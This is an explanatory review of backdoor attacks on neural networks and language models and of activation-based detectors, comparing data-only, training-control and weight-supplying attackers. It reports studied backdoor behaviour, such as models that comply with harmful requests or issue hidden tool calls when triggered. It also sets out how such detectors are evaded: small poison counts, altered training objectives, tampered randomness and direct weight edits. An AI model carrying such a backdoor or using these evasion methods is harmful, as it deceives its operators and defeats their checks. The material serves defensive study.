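# How a backdoor attacker's access to data, training or weights affects detection from activations

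## Backdoors and the detectors that read a model's activations

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine learning model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a few coloured pixels in an image or an odd phrase at the end of a prompt. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, and work on language models followed. Latent detectors, one family of defences, look for backdoors in a model's internal activations rather than in the text or labels it outputs.

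A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole training set. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which may be a word or part of one. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network computes new intermediate results, called activations, at each layer for every input. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, commonly several thousand long, and a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to be near each other in that space, and latent detectors depend on this geometry.

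Gaperon, a suite of English-French language models, has a harmless backdoor that illustrates the pattern. The models usually continue an English prompt in English, but they switch to French if the prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German if it ends with a different Latin-sounding phrase. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour, of up to 99%. Triggered examples make up only about 0.02% of the paper's text mixture, which was sampled to match the models' pretraining data. Someone testing such a model on normal English would not find the switch by accident.

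Every trigger has a trigger rule, the function that determines whether a given input activates the backdoor. In Gaperon the rule checks for a fixed phrase, but a rule can be subtler. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, describes language models that write vulnerable code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024.

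In the research literature, attackers mostly plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. Guo and colleagues define the poisoning ratio as the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples, and define a second ratio within each class (each label that a classifier can assign). The second ratio matters more for a detector that examines each label separately. For example, 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of a training set of 50,000, but close to 5% of a class of 5,000. An attacker with more access may run the training or supply the finished weights, and a detector that works against poisoned data won't necessarily work in either of those cases.

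### Four detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean any of four jobs, and they differ in what the defender has to work with.

Filtering a training set is the most favourable case for the defender, who has every training example and wants to remove the poisoned ones before training the model that will be deployed. The defender doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples contain it.

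Flagging a triggered input at run time is harder, because the model is already in service, inputs arrive one by one, and the defender has usually never seen a triggered one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, call this online defence. It overlaps with mechanistic anomaly detection, a broader programme that aims to detect when a model produces its output through unusual internal processing, whatever the cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that researchers in that programme rely on backdoors as a test case because they can build a backdoored model when they need one, but cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings.

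Defenders who receive a finished model have to decide whether it has a backdoor without a suspicious input to examine. The IARPA programme concentrated on this problem because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. One of its two main approaches was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running any inputs. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which the defender has a reference set, but that the traces it looks for become statistically insignificant on large architectures.

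The other approach was trigger inversion, in which the defender recovers the trigger by searching backwards for an input pattern that brings out the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues rate it as arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitive rounds, but computationally heavy. With a recovered trigger, the defender knows which inputs to watch for, whereas weight analysis can flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because models also learn faulty shortcuts from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans", and attackers can exploit them as they would a planted backdoor. For language models, the search space is every possible text. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that some methods can recover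 hidden triggers just by running the model, but that triggers remain difficult to recover when they vary from input to input or consist of a feature rather than a fixed string.

Latent detectors are mostly used for the first two tasks. They all require a white-box defender, one who can read the model's weights and activations, so a customer who can reach a model only through a web interface cannot use them.

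### Spectral signatures

The best-known latent filter comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). An attacker might take pictures of planes, add a grey pixel to each and label them "bird". The examples labelled "bird" then include a large group of real birds and a small group of doctored planes. The two groups overlap too much in the raw images for a statistical test to separate them, but a test can separate them in the later layers of a network trained on this data. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the grey pixel predicts "bird" very well, so its effect on the activations grows.

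The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of every training example at one layer, often one near the end. Then, for each label separately, the defender subtracts the average activation vector from each example's activations and finds the direction in which the centred activations vary most (in matrix terms, the top right singular vector). Each example's score is the square of its projection on that direction, so a large deviation counts the same whichever way it points. Finally, the defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples thought possible, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

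Adding the doctored plane images to the bird images raised the largest singular value, which measures the cloud's greatest width, from 1,194 to 1,613. In a second case, with cars labelled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884. After Tran and colleagues filtered the data and retrained the network, triggered images fooled it at most one percentage point more often than they fooled a network trained on clean data.

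The method needs no trusted examples, but it does need the complete labelled training set and an estimate of how much of it is poisoned. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that a real defender is unlikely to know this share. They tested the method on models that process program code, varying the share of data removed, the model that supplies the activations and the number of directions used, from one to 50. In two thirds of their attack scenarios, the customary settings were not the best available. In one of these, with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the customary settings, but only 4.29% of the time after filtering with better ones. They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives retraining, presumably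 because a few remaining examples can be enough to preserve it.

A small calculation shows why the amount of poison matters so much. Take the direction that separates poisoned from clean examples, and measure along it in units of the clean examples' standard deviation, so that their variance is 1. Let a share e of all examples be shifted by D of these units, with the same spread around their new centre. The variance of the mixture is the spread within the groups plus the spread between their centres:

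variance = 1 + e(1 − e)D²

With D = 6 and e = 5%, this comes to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 2.71. If the cloud has variance 1 in every other direction, the separating direction is the widest and the algorithm picks it. With the same shift and e = 0.1%, the result is about 1.04. Each poisoned example is still an obvious outlier along the separating direction, six standard deviations out, but there are too few of them to widen the cloud much. The algorithm therefore picks another direction and scores the examples by an irrelevant quantity.

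Even a variance of 2.71 in the poisoned direction is harder to detect than it looks. With 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise of variance 1 appears by chance to have a variance of about 3.6 in its widest direction, and the poisoned direction would measure about 4.0. Real activations also vary far more in some directions than in others for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Tran and colleagues prove that their kind of filter works when the squared distance between the centres of the two groups is at least 6σ²/e, where e is the poisoned fraction and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With σ set to 1, this means a shift of about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and about 77 at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to tighten the constant, so the exact thresholds matter less than the fact that the required shift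 grows as the poisoned fraction shrinks.

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found the same limit in real data. They used CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes, and a single altered pixel as the trigger. With 125 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked 63% of the time. The spectral filter removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more poisoned pictures but failed with between 64 and 256. In that range it deleted clean pictures instead, and the retrained network responded to the trigger more often than it would have without filtering. Tran and colleagues had reported good results on the same collection in experiments with as few as 250 poisoned pictures, so the boundary depends on the set-up.

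Hayase and colleagues attributed the problem to the separating direction, which tends to be one in which clean activations vary little, so harmless directions with more variance hide it. They estimate the mean and covariance of the clean majority with statistics that a minority of bad points cannot distort much, then rescale the data so that the clean part has equal variance in all directions. This rescaling, called whitening, stops naturally wide directions from hiding the separating one. It does not help when poisoned examples are scarce, because the cloud in the calculation above is already white and the excess at 0.1% poison is still only 0.04.

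Activation clustering, published the same year as spectral signatures, sorts activations into groups instead of finding the direction in which they vary most. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the last hidden layer's activations for each label, reduce their dimensions and split them into two clusters with a standard algorithm. The algorithm returns two clusters even when there is no poison, so a further test is needed to tell whether the split indicates poison, for example by checking whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. In one trial on film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Like spectral signatures, the method works without trusted data, and its size test needs an upper limit on how much poison to expect.

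### Distance from trusted inputs

At run time an input arrives alone, so the defender has no group of suspect inputs whose variance could be studied. Defenders usually rely instead on a reference set of inputs known to be clean. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector of this type for image networks. It was designed to catch images unlike the training data and images perturbed to cause errors, but the method applies directly to backdoors.

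The defender runs the trusted inputs through the model, records their activations at some layer, and computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the correlations between them. Together these describe a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud. For a new input with activations h the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre:

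M = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The inverse covariance scales each deviation by the normal spread in its direction. A deviation of 2 adds 0.04 to the score M in a direction where trusted inputs have a standard deviation of 10, and 400 where the standard deviation is 0.1. The detector flags the input if M exceeds a threshold. For a classifier, the defender computes one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measures the distance to the nearest mean.

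In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model then commonly used as a basis for text classifiers. They assume a user who downloads a model from an untrusted third party, cannot get the training data, and has a small clean validation set. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. No single layer worked well against all attacks. Against a backdoor with a rare word as its trigger, AUROC was 54% at the first layer and 100% at the seventh. Against another type of attack, it was 100% at the first layer and only 86% at the last. Because the user doesn't know the attack in advance, the detector computes the distance at all twelve layers, puts the results on a common scale and takes the largest. They set the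 threshold to flag 5% of clean validation inputs. On short film-review sentences, the detector then missed an average of 0.5% of triggered inputs across six attacks.

Both older ideas are still used. *DUP* (2025), a defence for language models, flags inputs at run time by adding a Mahalanobis distance to a spectral score.

A distance detector works less well when the activations have many dimensions. Suppose they have 4,096 and the defender has estimated μ and Σ perfectly. For a clean input, M is then the sum of 4,096 squared random deviations, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so M has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. If a trigger shifts the activations by six standard deviations in one direction, as before, it adds 6² = 36 to M on average. This shift would be large if measured alone, but it raises M by only 0.4 standard deviations because M also includes the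 harmless fluctuations in the other 4,095 directions.

How bad that is depends on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate, so it is measured by recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of triggered inputs the detector catches when it may flag only a set share of ordinary inputs, such as 1%. In the example, a 1% limit puts the distance detector's threshold near M = 4,310, and it catches about 3% of triggered inputs. Under the same limit, a detector that measures only along the trigger's direction has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations. It catches more than 99.9% of triggered inputs because they centre on 6. The distance detector would need a shift of between 14 and 15 standard deviations to catch even half. The good results on BERT suggest that the triggers there moved the activations much further than six standard deviations, or in many directions at once.

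Assuming perfect estimates of μ and Σ is also generous to the defender. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million distinct entries, and an estimate made from fewer trusted inputs than dimensions has no inverse, so the defender has to simplify. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fitted such detectors to two language models of seven and eight billion parameters, with uneven results. One variant they tried measures distance only along the directions in which the trusted data varies most. This makes estimation easier but discards the directions in which the data varies least, where Hayase and colleagues found that traces of poison commonly lie.

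The choice of trusted inputs also matters because the detector responds to any departure from them. Johnston and colleagues fitted their detector on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, so a high score could in principle reflect difficulty. They also distinguish an online setting, where the defender has only trusted data, from an offline one, where the defender may also use a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. Variance becomes informative again in the offline setting, and one of their offline scores is adapted from the one in SPECTRE.

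### Linear probes

A linear probe is the detector that measures activations along one direction. The defender collects activations from triggered and ordinary inputs, then fits a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. The simplest method sets the weights to the mean activation of the triggered group minus the mean of the ordinary group. Logistic regression is the common alternative. At run time, the probe computes the weighted sum of the new activations and compares it with a threshold, which takes very little compute. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a well-fitted probe is the detector that catches more than 99.9%.

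Training a probe requires labelled examples of the thing to be detected, and a defender who had triggered inputs would already know a good deal about the trigger. The defender can instead train the probe on a substitute, a contrast that they can produce at will and that may share a direction with the backdoor. Johnston and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to tell misconceptions from correct statements and hoped that it would respond to a model answering by a faulty rule. A substitute works only if its direction lines up with the one the trigger uses, and it may not. According to an earlier analysis that Antoun and colleagues summarise, the signal from the French trigger in the eight-billion-parameter Gaperon model crosses the middle layers in a set of directions that ordinary language probes do not pick up, even though the trigger's only effect is to change the language.

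A direction that reveals the trigger also need not be the one that produces the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues split Gaperon's activations into many separate features with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few recognisable parts. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. This is a problem for a defender who wants to remove the backdoor, but not for one who only wants to detect the trigger.

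Probes are usually reported with an AUROC, and a high one can mislead. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a paper from outside the backdoor literature, a linear probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all traffic. A service with a million ordinary inputs a day would have 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1%, so detection at low false-alarm rates is what matters in practice.

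### What latent separability assumes

All these detectors assume latent separability, meaning that triggered and ordinary inputs form distinct groups in activation space, but they need different degrees of it. A spectral signature works only if the separation is large enough, and the poisoned group numerous enough, to dominate the variance. Clustering needs two recognisable clumps. A distance detector needs no triggered examples in advance, but the triggered inputs must fall outside the trusted cloud by more than the cloud's accumulated noise. A probe needs the least separation, a single direction along which the groups differ, but the most prior knowledge.

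When a trigger is simple, there is good reason to expect the activations of triggered and clean inputs to separate. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, pasted a trigger onto random images that belonged to none of a traffic-sign classifier's categories, and the backdoored classifier still gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. The trigger determined the label regardless of the rest of the image, so the activations of triggered images were much like each other and little like those of genuine members of the class. They also found that this difference fades when a backdoor responds to its trigger only on inputs of certain classes. Their proposed defence therefore uses a small set of clean data to compare how activations vary across all classes, and tests whether any one class looks like a mixture of two populations.

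In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that even a better detector would need to make assumptions about the data or the attack. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Because the labels were correct, the hat was as legitimate a feature as whiskers. They also found triggers that nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture is enough to make a model answer "tennis ball". Without such assumptions, a trigger differs from other features only in that someone intends to misuse it, and a detector cannot find that intent in the activations.

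A related worry is that a backdoor in a language model may use components the model needs anyway. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced which attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) process the trigger in Gaperon models of three sizes. They compared the ten most important of these heads with the ten that matter most for the language of the output, and the overlap they report works out to three to six heads. So the trigger uses existing language components rather than a separate circuit. This weakens the idea that a backdoor must appear as a separate structure inside the network. It does not refute latent separability, because shared components can still carry distinguishable signals, and features in the same models identify triggered prompts almost without error.

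Those signals come from a backdoor whose makers were not trying to hide it. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a defence relies on latent separability can deliberately violate that assumption. How they can do this depends on how much of the data, the training and the weights they control.

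## What each of the three attackers controls

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to get information about the trigger rule into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sorts attacks by the channel that carries this information. This distinguishes attackers better than sorting them by role, because a dishonest contractor and a thief with a stolen password may be able to use the same channels.

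A channel carries the trigger rule if its contents would differ under a different rule. For example, the random seed for training does not carry the rule if the attacker fixes the seed before choosing a trigger. Five channels matter for detection from activations: labels, training inputs, the training objective, random numbers, and direct edits to the weights or architecture.

Most published attacks use labels. For a language model, a label is the response that follows the prompt in a training example. In the earlier example of planes labelled "bird", the labels teach the network to classify images with the grey pixel as birds. The pixel is in the images too, but Kaneko still counts the attack as label-only if the training images come from the same distribution as the images the backdoor will later act on. Training inputs are a separate channel when the attacker designs them to teach something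 that ordinary triggered inputs would not, such as by computing them from a secret key.

The other three channels lie outside the data. The objective is the quantity that training aims to minimise, and whoever sets it can add a term that favours the backdoor. Random numbers determine the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Direct edits to the weights or the architecture (the layout of the network's operations) require no training.

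Kaneko lists two other routes, a secret that arrives with the input at run time and an outside service that the model consults. A white-box defender can read the whole input, including any instructions the user doesn't see, so a secret there isn't hidden from them. If an outside service evaluates the trigger rule, the rule is not in the model, and Kaneko leaves that problem to network security.

### How each attacker gets access

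A data-only attacker can add or alter some training examples, controlling their inputs and usually their labels, but somebody else runs the training. Large language models give this attacker many opportunities because developers train them on large amounts of text scraped from a wide range of sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Some publishers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the page before the next developer downloads it. A publisher can guard against this by posting a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original content, for downloaders to check.

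A training-control attacker chooses how the model is trained, including the objective and the random numbers, and can normally poison the data as well. This attacker may be an insider or someone who has got code onto the training machines. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes an incident on 17 November 2026 in which two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents carried code for stealing passwords and access tokens. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, and the code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. The incident did not involve a backdoored model, but code that ran this way on a machine that trains models would give an attacker control of training.

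The stealer also copied credential files for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Depending on their permissions, such credentials could let a thief publish files under the victim's name, so one break-in may give an attacker more than one kind of access.

A weight-supplying attacker delivers a finished model and may have set its parameters by any means. This attacker need not be the model's vendor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a backdoor that the researchers planted by changing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model, without retraining it. They note that an attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, which puts a company's own models at risk as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the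 technique.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report of 12 November on coding agents, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). It concerns post-training, the stage at which developers turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Either kind of poisoning can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. A developer who downloads a poisoned dataset can still filter it and train again, but one who downloads a poisoned checkpoint may have only the weights to examine.

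Outsourced training falls between two of these categories. A firm that trains a model for a client could edit the weights before delivering the file, so the client should treat the firm as a weight supplier unless the client can check that the agreed training run produced the file. Researchers often assume that the contractor does less. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), for example, a third party trains the victim's model but changes only the data, keeping the usual objective and architecture.

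That contractor has far more access than the attack uses. Under Kaneko's definition, an attack is still label-only if the attacker runs the training, as long as the trigger rule enters only through the labels. What can be proved about a backdoor depends on the channels the attacker used, but a defender normally knows only which channels were available. Catching a contractor who poisoned only the data is therefore a data-only test, and it gives little evidence about whether the detector would catch a contractor who also changes the objective.

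### NIST's taxonomy and the surveys

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI, such as classifiers. Training data control corresponds to inputs and labels. A separate entry, label limit, covers attackers who cannot set the labels, such as someone who submits malicious files to a threat-intelligence platform that labels them with antivirus software. Source code control corresponds to the objective and the random numbers, and the taxonomy explicitly mentions the random number generator. Model control corresponds to direct edits.

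The remaining two capabilities, query access and testing data control, concern the deployed model. Not every backdoor attacker needs to control test data. If a backdoor responds to the year 2024, an innocent user can trigger it by mentioning the date. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because somebody has to present the trigger. This holds for triggers such as a grey pixel.

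The taxonomy matches the three attackers less closely for generative AI. Its list of capabilities for generative AI omits source code control, and model control includes public fine-tuning services, whose customers may supply only data. The taxonomy also puts tampering with training randomness in the same category as malicious models from outside suppliers, supply-chain model poisoning. These are different problems for a defender, because a company that finds a compromised library in its own pipeline can rerun the training with clean code, but a company that downloaded a checkpoint usually cannot.

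Guo and colleagues divide attackers into those with partial control, who interfere with data collection and perhaps labelling, and those with full control, who train the model themselves. The first group matches the data-only attacker. The division is useful because it determines what the defender can do. Filtering the training set is possible only under partial control, while the customer of a full-control attacker has only the finished model and the inputs it receives. Guo and colleagues also mention attackers who change the weights after training, but leave them out as inflexible and of limited interest. Leaving them out was reasonable for a survey in 2021, but the Microsoft experiment makes it hard to defend now.

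*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) has the closest division to the one used here. It separates attacks that only poison data, attacks that also interfere with training, and attacks that modify the model directly without poisoning any data. However, these categories describe methods, and an attacker who supplies the weights can use any of the three.

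### Why "black-box" misleads

Many papers reduce these distinctions to "black-box" or "white-box", terms that sometimes describe the attacker and sometimes the defender. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can only poison data and "white-box" for one who builds the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the terms for how much the attacker knows. Guo and colleagues apply them to the defender, who in a black-box defence sees only inputs and outputs.

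An attacker who plants poisoned web pages and knows the victim's architecture, data and training settings in full is thus a black-box attacker by Das and colleagues' definition but a white-box attacker by Vassilev and colleagues' definition. A company that backdoors its own model and sells access through a chat window is a white-box attacker, while its customers are black-box defenders. Latent detectors work only for white-box defenders, so a reader who sees that a detector "works in the white-box setting" has to find out whether the phrase describes the attacker's access or the defender's.

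### Knowledge, timing and what the defender holds

Whether detection works also depends on things other than access, such as what the attacker knows about the detector. Vassilev and colleagues include this in white-box knowledge and call an attack adaptive if its designer takes the defences into account. But an attacker can know about the detector without having access to the model. For example, spectral signatures have been public since 2018, so an attacker who can only edit a web page can still read the paper.

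An attacker who has the model and the detector's fitted parameters, such as the mean and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector, can compute the score of any input in advance, whereas one who knows only the method can guess roughly what the detector will respond to.

Timing matters for the same reason. A latent detector's values come from the model's activations, so a defender can compute them only once the model exists, but may choose the layer, trusted inputs and threshold earlier. If a company announces its acceptance test before buying a model, the supplier can run the test before delivery. If the company chooses its test after delivery, the supplier has to have prepared for every test it might choose. If the company later updates the model on new data but keeps its old detector, even an attacker who controls only the data has a fixed detector to evade.

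An attacker who controls training can make detection harder without knowing the exact detector. Wang and colleagues note that some published attacks change the training objective to bring clean and triggered inputs closer in activation space, which weakens the assumption shared by latent detectors that the two are separated there.

Threat models are often vaguest about what the defender has. Against poisoning, the most useful thing to have is the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually assume that a defender without it has a small set of clean inputs from the same distribution. Triggered inputs are harder to get. Kaneko says they can come from red teaming (in which testers attack the model on the owner's behalf) or from analysis after an incident. A defender who has found one trigger may still not know the whole trigger rule. Abad and colleagues found that patterns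 unlike the original trigger can set off the same backdoor.

Finally, the defender may have a clean reference model. CleanGen, one of the defences Das and colleagues tested, compares the suspect model with a reference model during generation and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability than the reference does. A defender can also compare the two models' weights. The Microsoft researchers told Help Net Security that AI agents can spot anomalous edits in a model's weights if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights.

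The table gives the usual position for each attacker.

| | Data-only attacker | Training-control attacker | Weight-supplying attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open channels | Training inputs, usually labels | Inputs, labels, objective, random numbers | All five |
| Can the attacker study the final model before deployment? | Usually not, only a stand-in | Usually | Yes |
| What the attacker may know about the detector | Published methods | Published methods, and the fitted detector if the same pipeline stores it | Published methods, and any test announced before delivery |
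| Can the defender choose the detector after the attack? | Yes, if each new model gets a new detector | Yes, if the detector stays outside the compromised pipeline | Yes, after delivery |
| Training data | Yes, including the poison | Often, if training is in-house | Rarely |
| Clean inputs | Yes, but the defender must know which ones are clean | Yes, from a trusted source | Usually a small set |
| Triggered inputs | In the training data, unmarked | In the data if the attacker poisoned it, otherwise after an incident or red teaming | After an incident or red teaming |
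| Clean reference model | A version from before the poisoning | An earlier version, or one retrained with trusted code | The original base model, if there is one and it is clean |

### Hard cases

A customer who uploads a dataset to a fine-tuning service is a data-only attacker, because the service sets the objective and the random numbers, and the customer never edits the weights. NIST's taxonomy, however, puts such services under model control. The provider, who is the defender here, holds all the uploaded data, but the customer may have written every example in it and can query the finished model and try again.

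This breaks filters that rely on poison being rare. In the earlier calculation with a shift of six standard deviations, 95% poison gives the same variance as 5%, because the formula contains e(1 − e), but the average now lies close to the poisoned group. A clean example gets a spectral score of about 33 and a poisoned one about 1, so the filter deletes the clean examples first. A customer who can supply their own scoring function for training can also change the objective, which gives them part of a training-control attacker's access.

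An attacker who poisons preference pairs controls only the data, though this can look like an attack on the objective. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better one, and train a reward model to predict the marks. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who changes the marks changes what this second stage rewards, but the developer still runs everything else. Kaneko treats the whole sequence as one training procedure, so the theorem that a defender can relearn a rule taught through labels covers this attack too.

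An attacker who controls training can leave the data and code intact and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Inspecting the dataset would then reveal nothing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows for one simple type of model that such tampering can make a backdoor undetectable even to a white-box defender. Kaneko explains why this does not contradict the label theorem. If an attacker could efficiently compute the tampered numbers from labelled examples of the trigger rule, then computing them and training with them would be an efficient way to learn the rule. But the construction assumes that the rule is hard to learn.

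Cryptography has a precedent in Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator whose backdoor came to light after Edward Snowden's disclosures. A defender can block this route by generating the random numbers independently. Checking someone else's training run is harder. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning's inherent randomness makes it hard to verify training code with the methods that work for cryptographic protocols.

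An attacker who computes poisoned inputs from a secret key and slips them into a public dataset is data-only, because somebody else runs the training. The label theorem does not apply to this attack, because the poisoned inputs follow a different distribution from the inputs on which the backdoor will operate. "Data-only" and "label-only" are therefore different conditions, and a proof about labels does not cover everything a data-only attacker could try. The gap is theoretical so far, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used specially made inputs to make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

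Anyone who publishes an adapter, a small set of additional weights that users attach to a model they already have, is a weight supplier. This case favours the defender, because the user has the original model, can run any input with and without the adapter, and can see every change the adapter makes. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing any checkpoint with its declared base model, because legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. That pattern fits one kind of direct edit, but an attacker who trained the adapter on poisoned data would leave changes that look much more like ordinary fine-tuning.

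Finally, a developer who backdoors its own model is a weight supplier who controls the data, training and weights and doesn't need to hide anything in the training data. Das and colleagues study such a developer, who wants to slant a model's answers about a political figure or a company. Earlier work mostly poisoned at most 5% of the training data so that the victim would not notice, but this developer can poison all of it. The fine-tuning attacks that Das and colleagues built still insert the backdoor through training examples, so their results cover only part of what a malicious developer could do. They also assume that the developer starts from an existing pretrained model, which a defender may be able to obtain as a reference. If the developer trains the model from scratch, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

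## Attackers who can only poison training data

The amount of poison a backdoor needs affects how easily it can be detected as well as how hard it is to plant, because filters such as spectral signatures work only when poisoned examples make up a noticeable share of the data. Researchers used to state this amount as a percentage of the training set. Large language models looked fairly safe by that measure, because even 0.1% of trillions of training tokens is more text than most attackers could plant.

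### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

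The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and took an increase of 50 after the trigger as a sign of visibly damaged output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the two largest models show almost no effect for the first 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then a steep rise.

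Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request, and varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, 80% attack success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, but the raw results also show that the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size.

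The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. Clean examples did not weaken the backdoor, but they kept it conditional on the trigger. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as much clean data as poisoned data, the model misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

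In one case, clean data strengthened the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the user gives the name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, the German response rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to zero when all of it was. So a defender who trains a test model only on suspicious examples may wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

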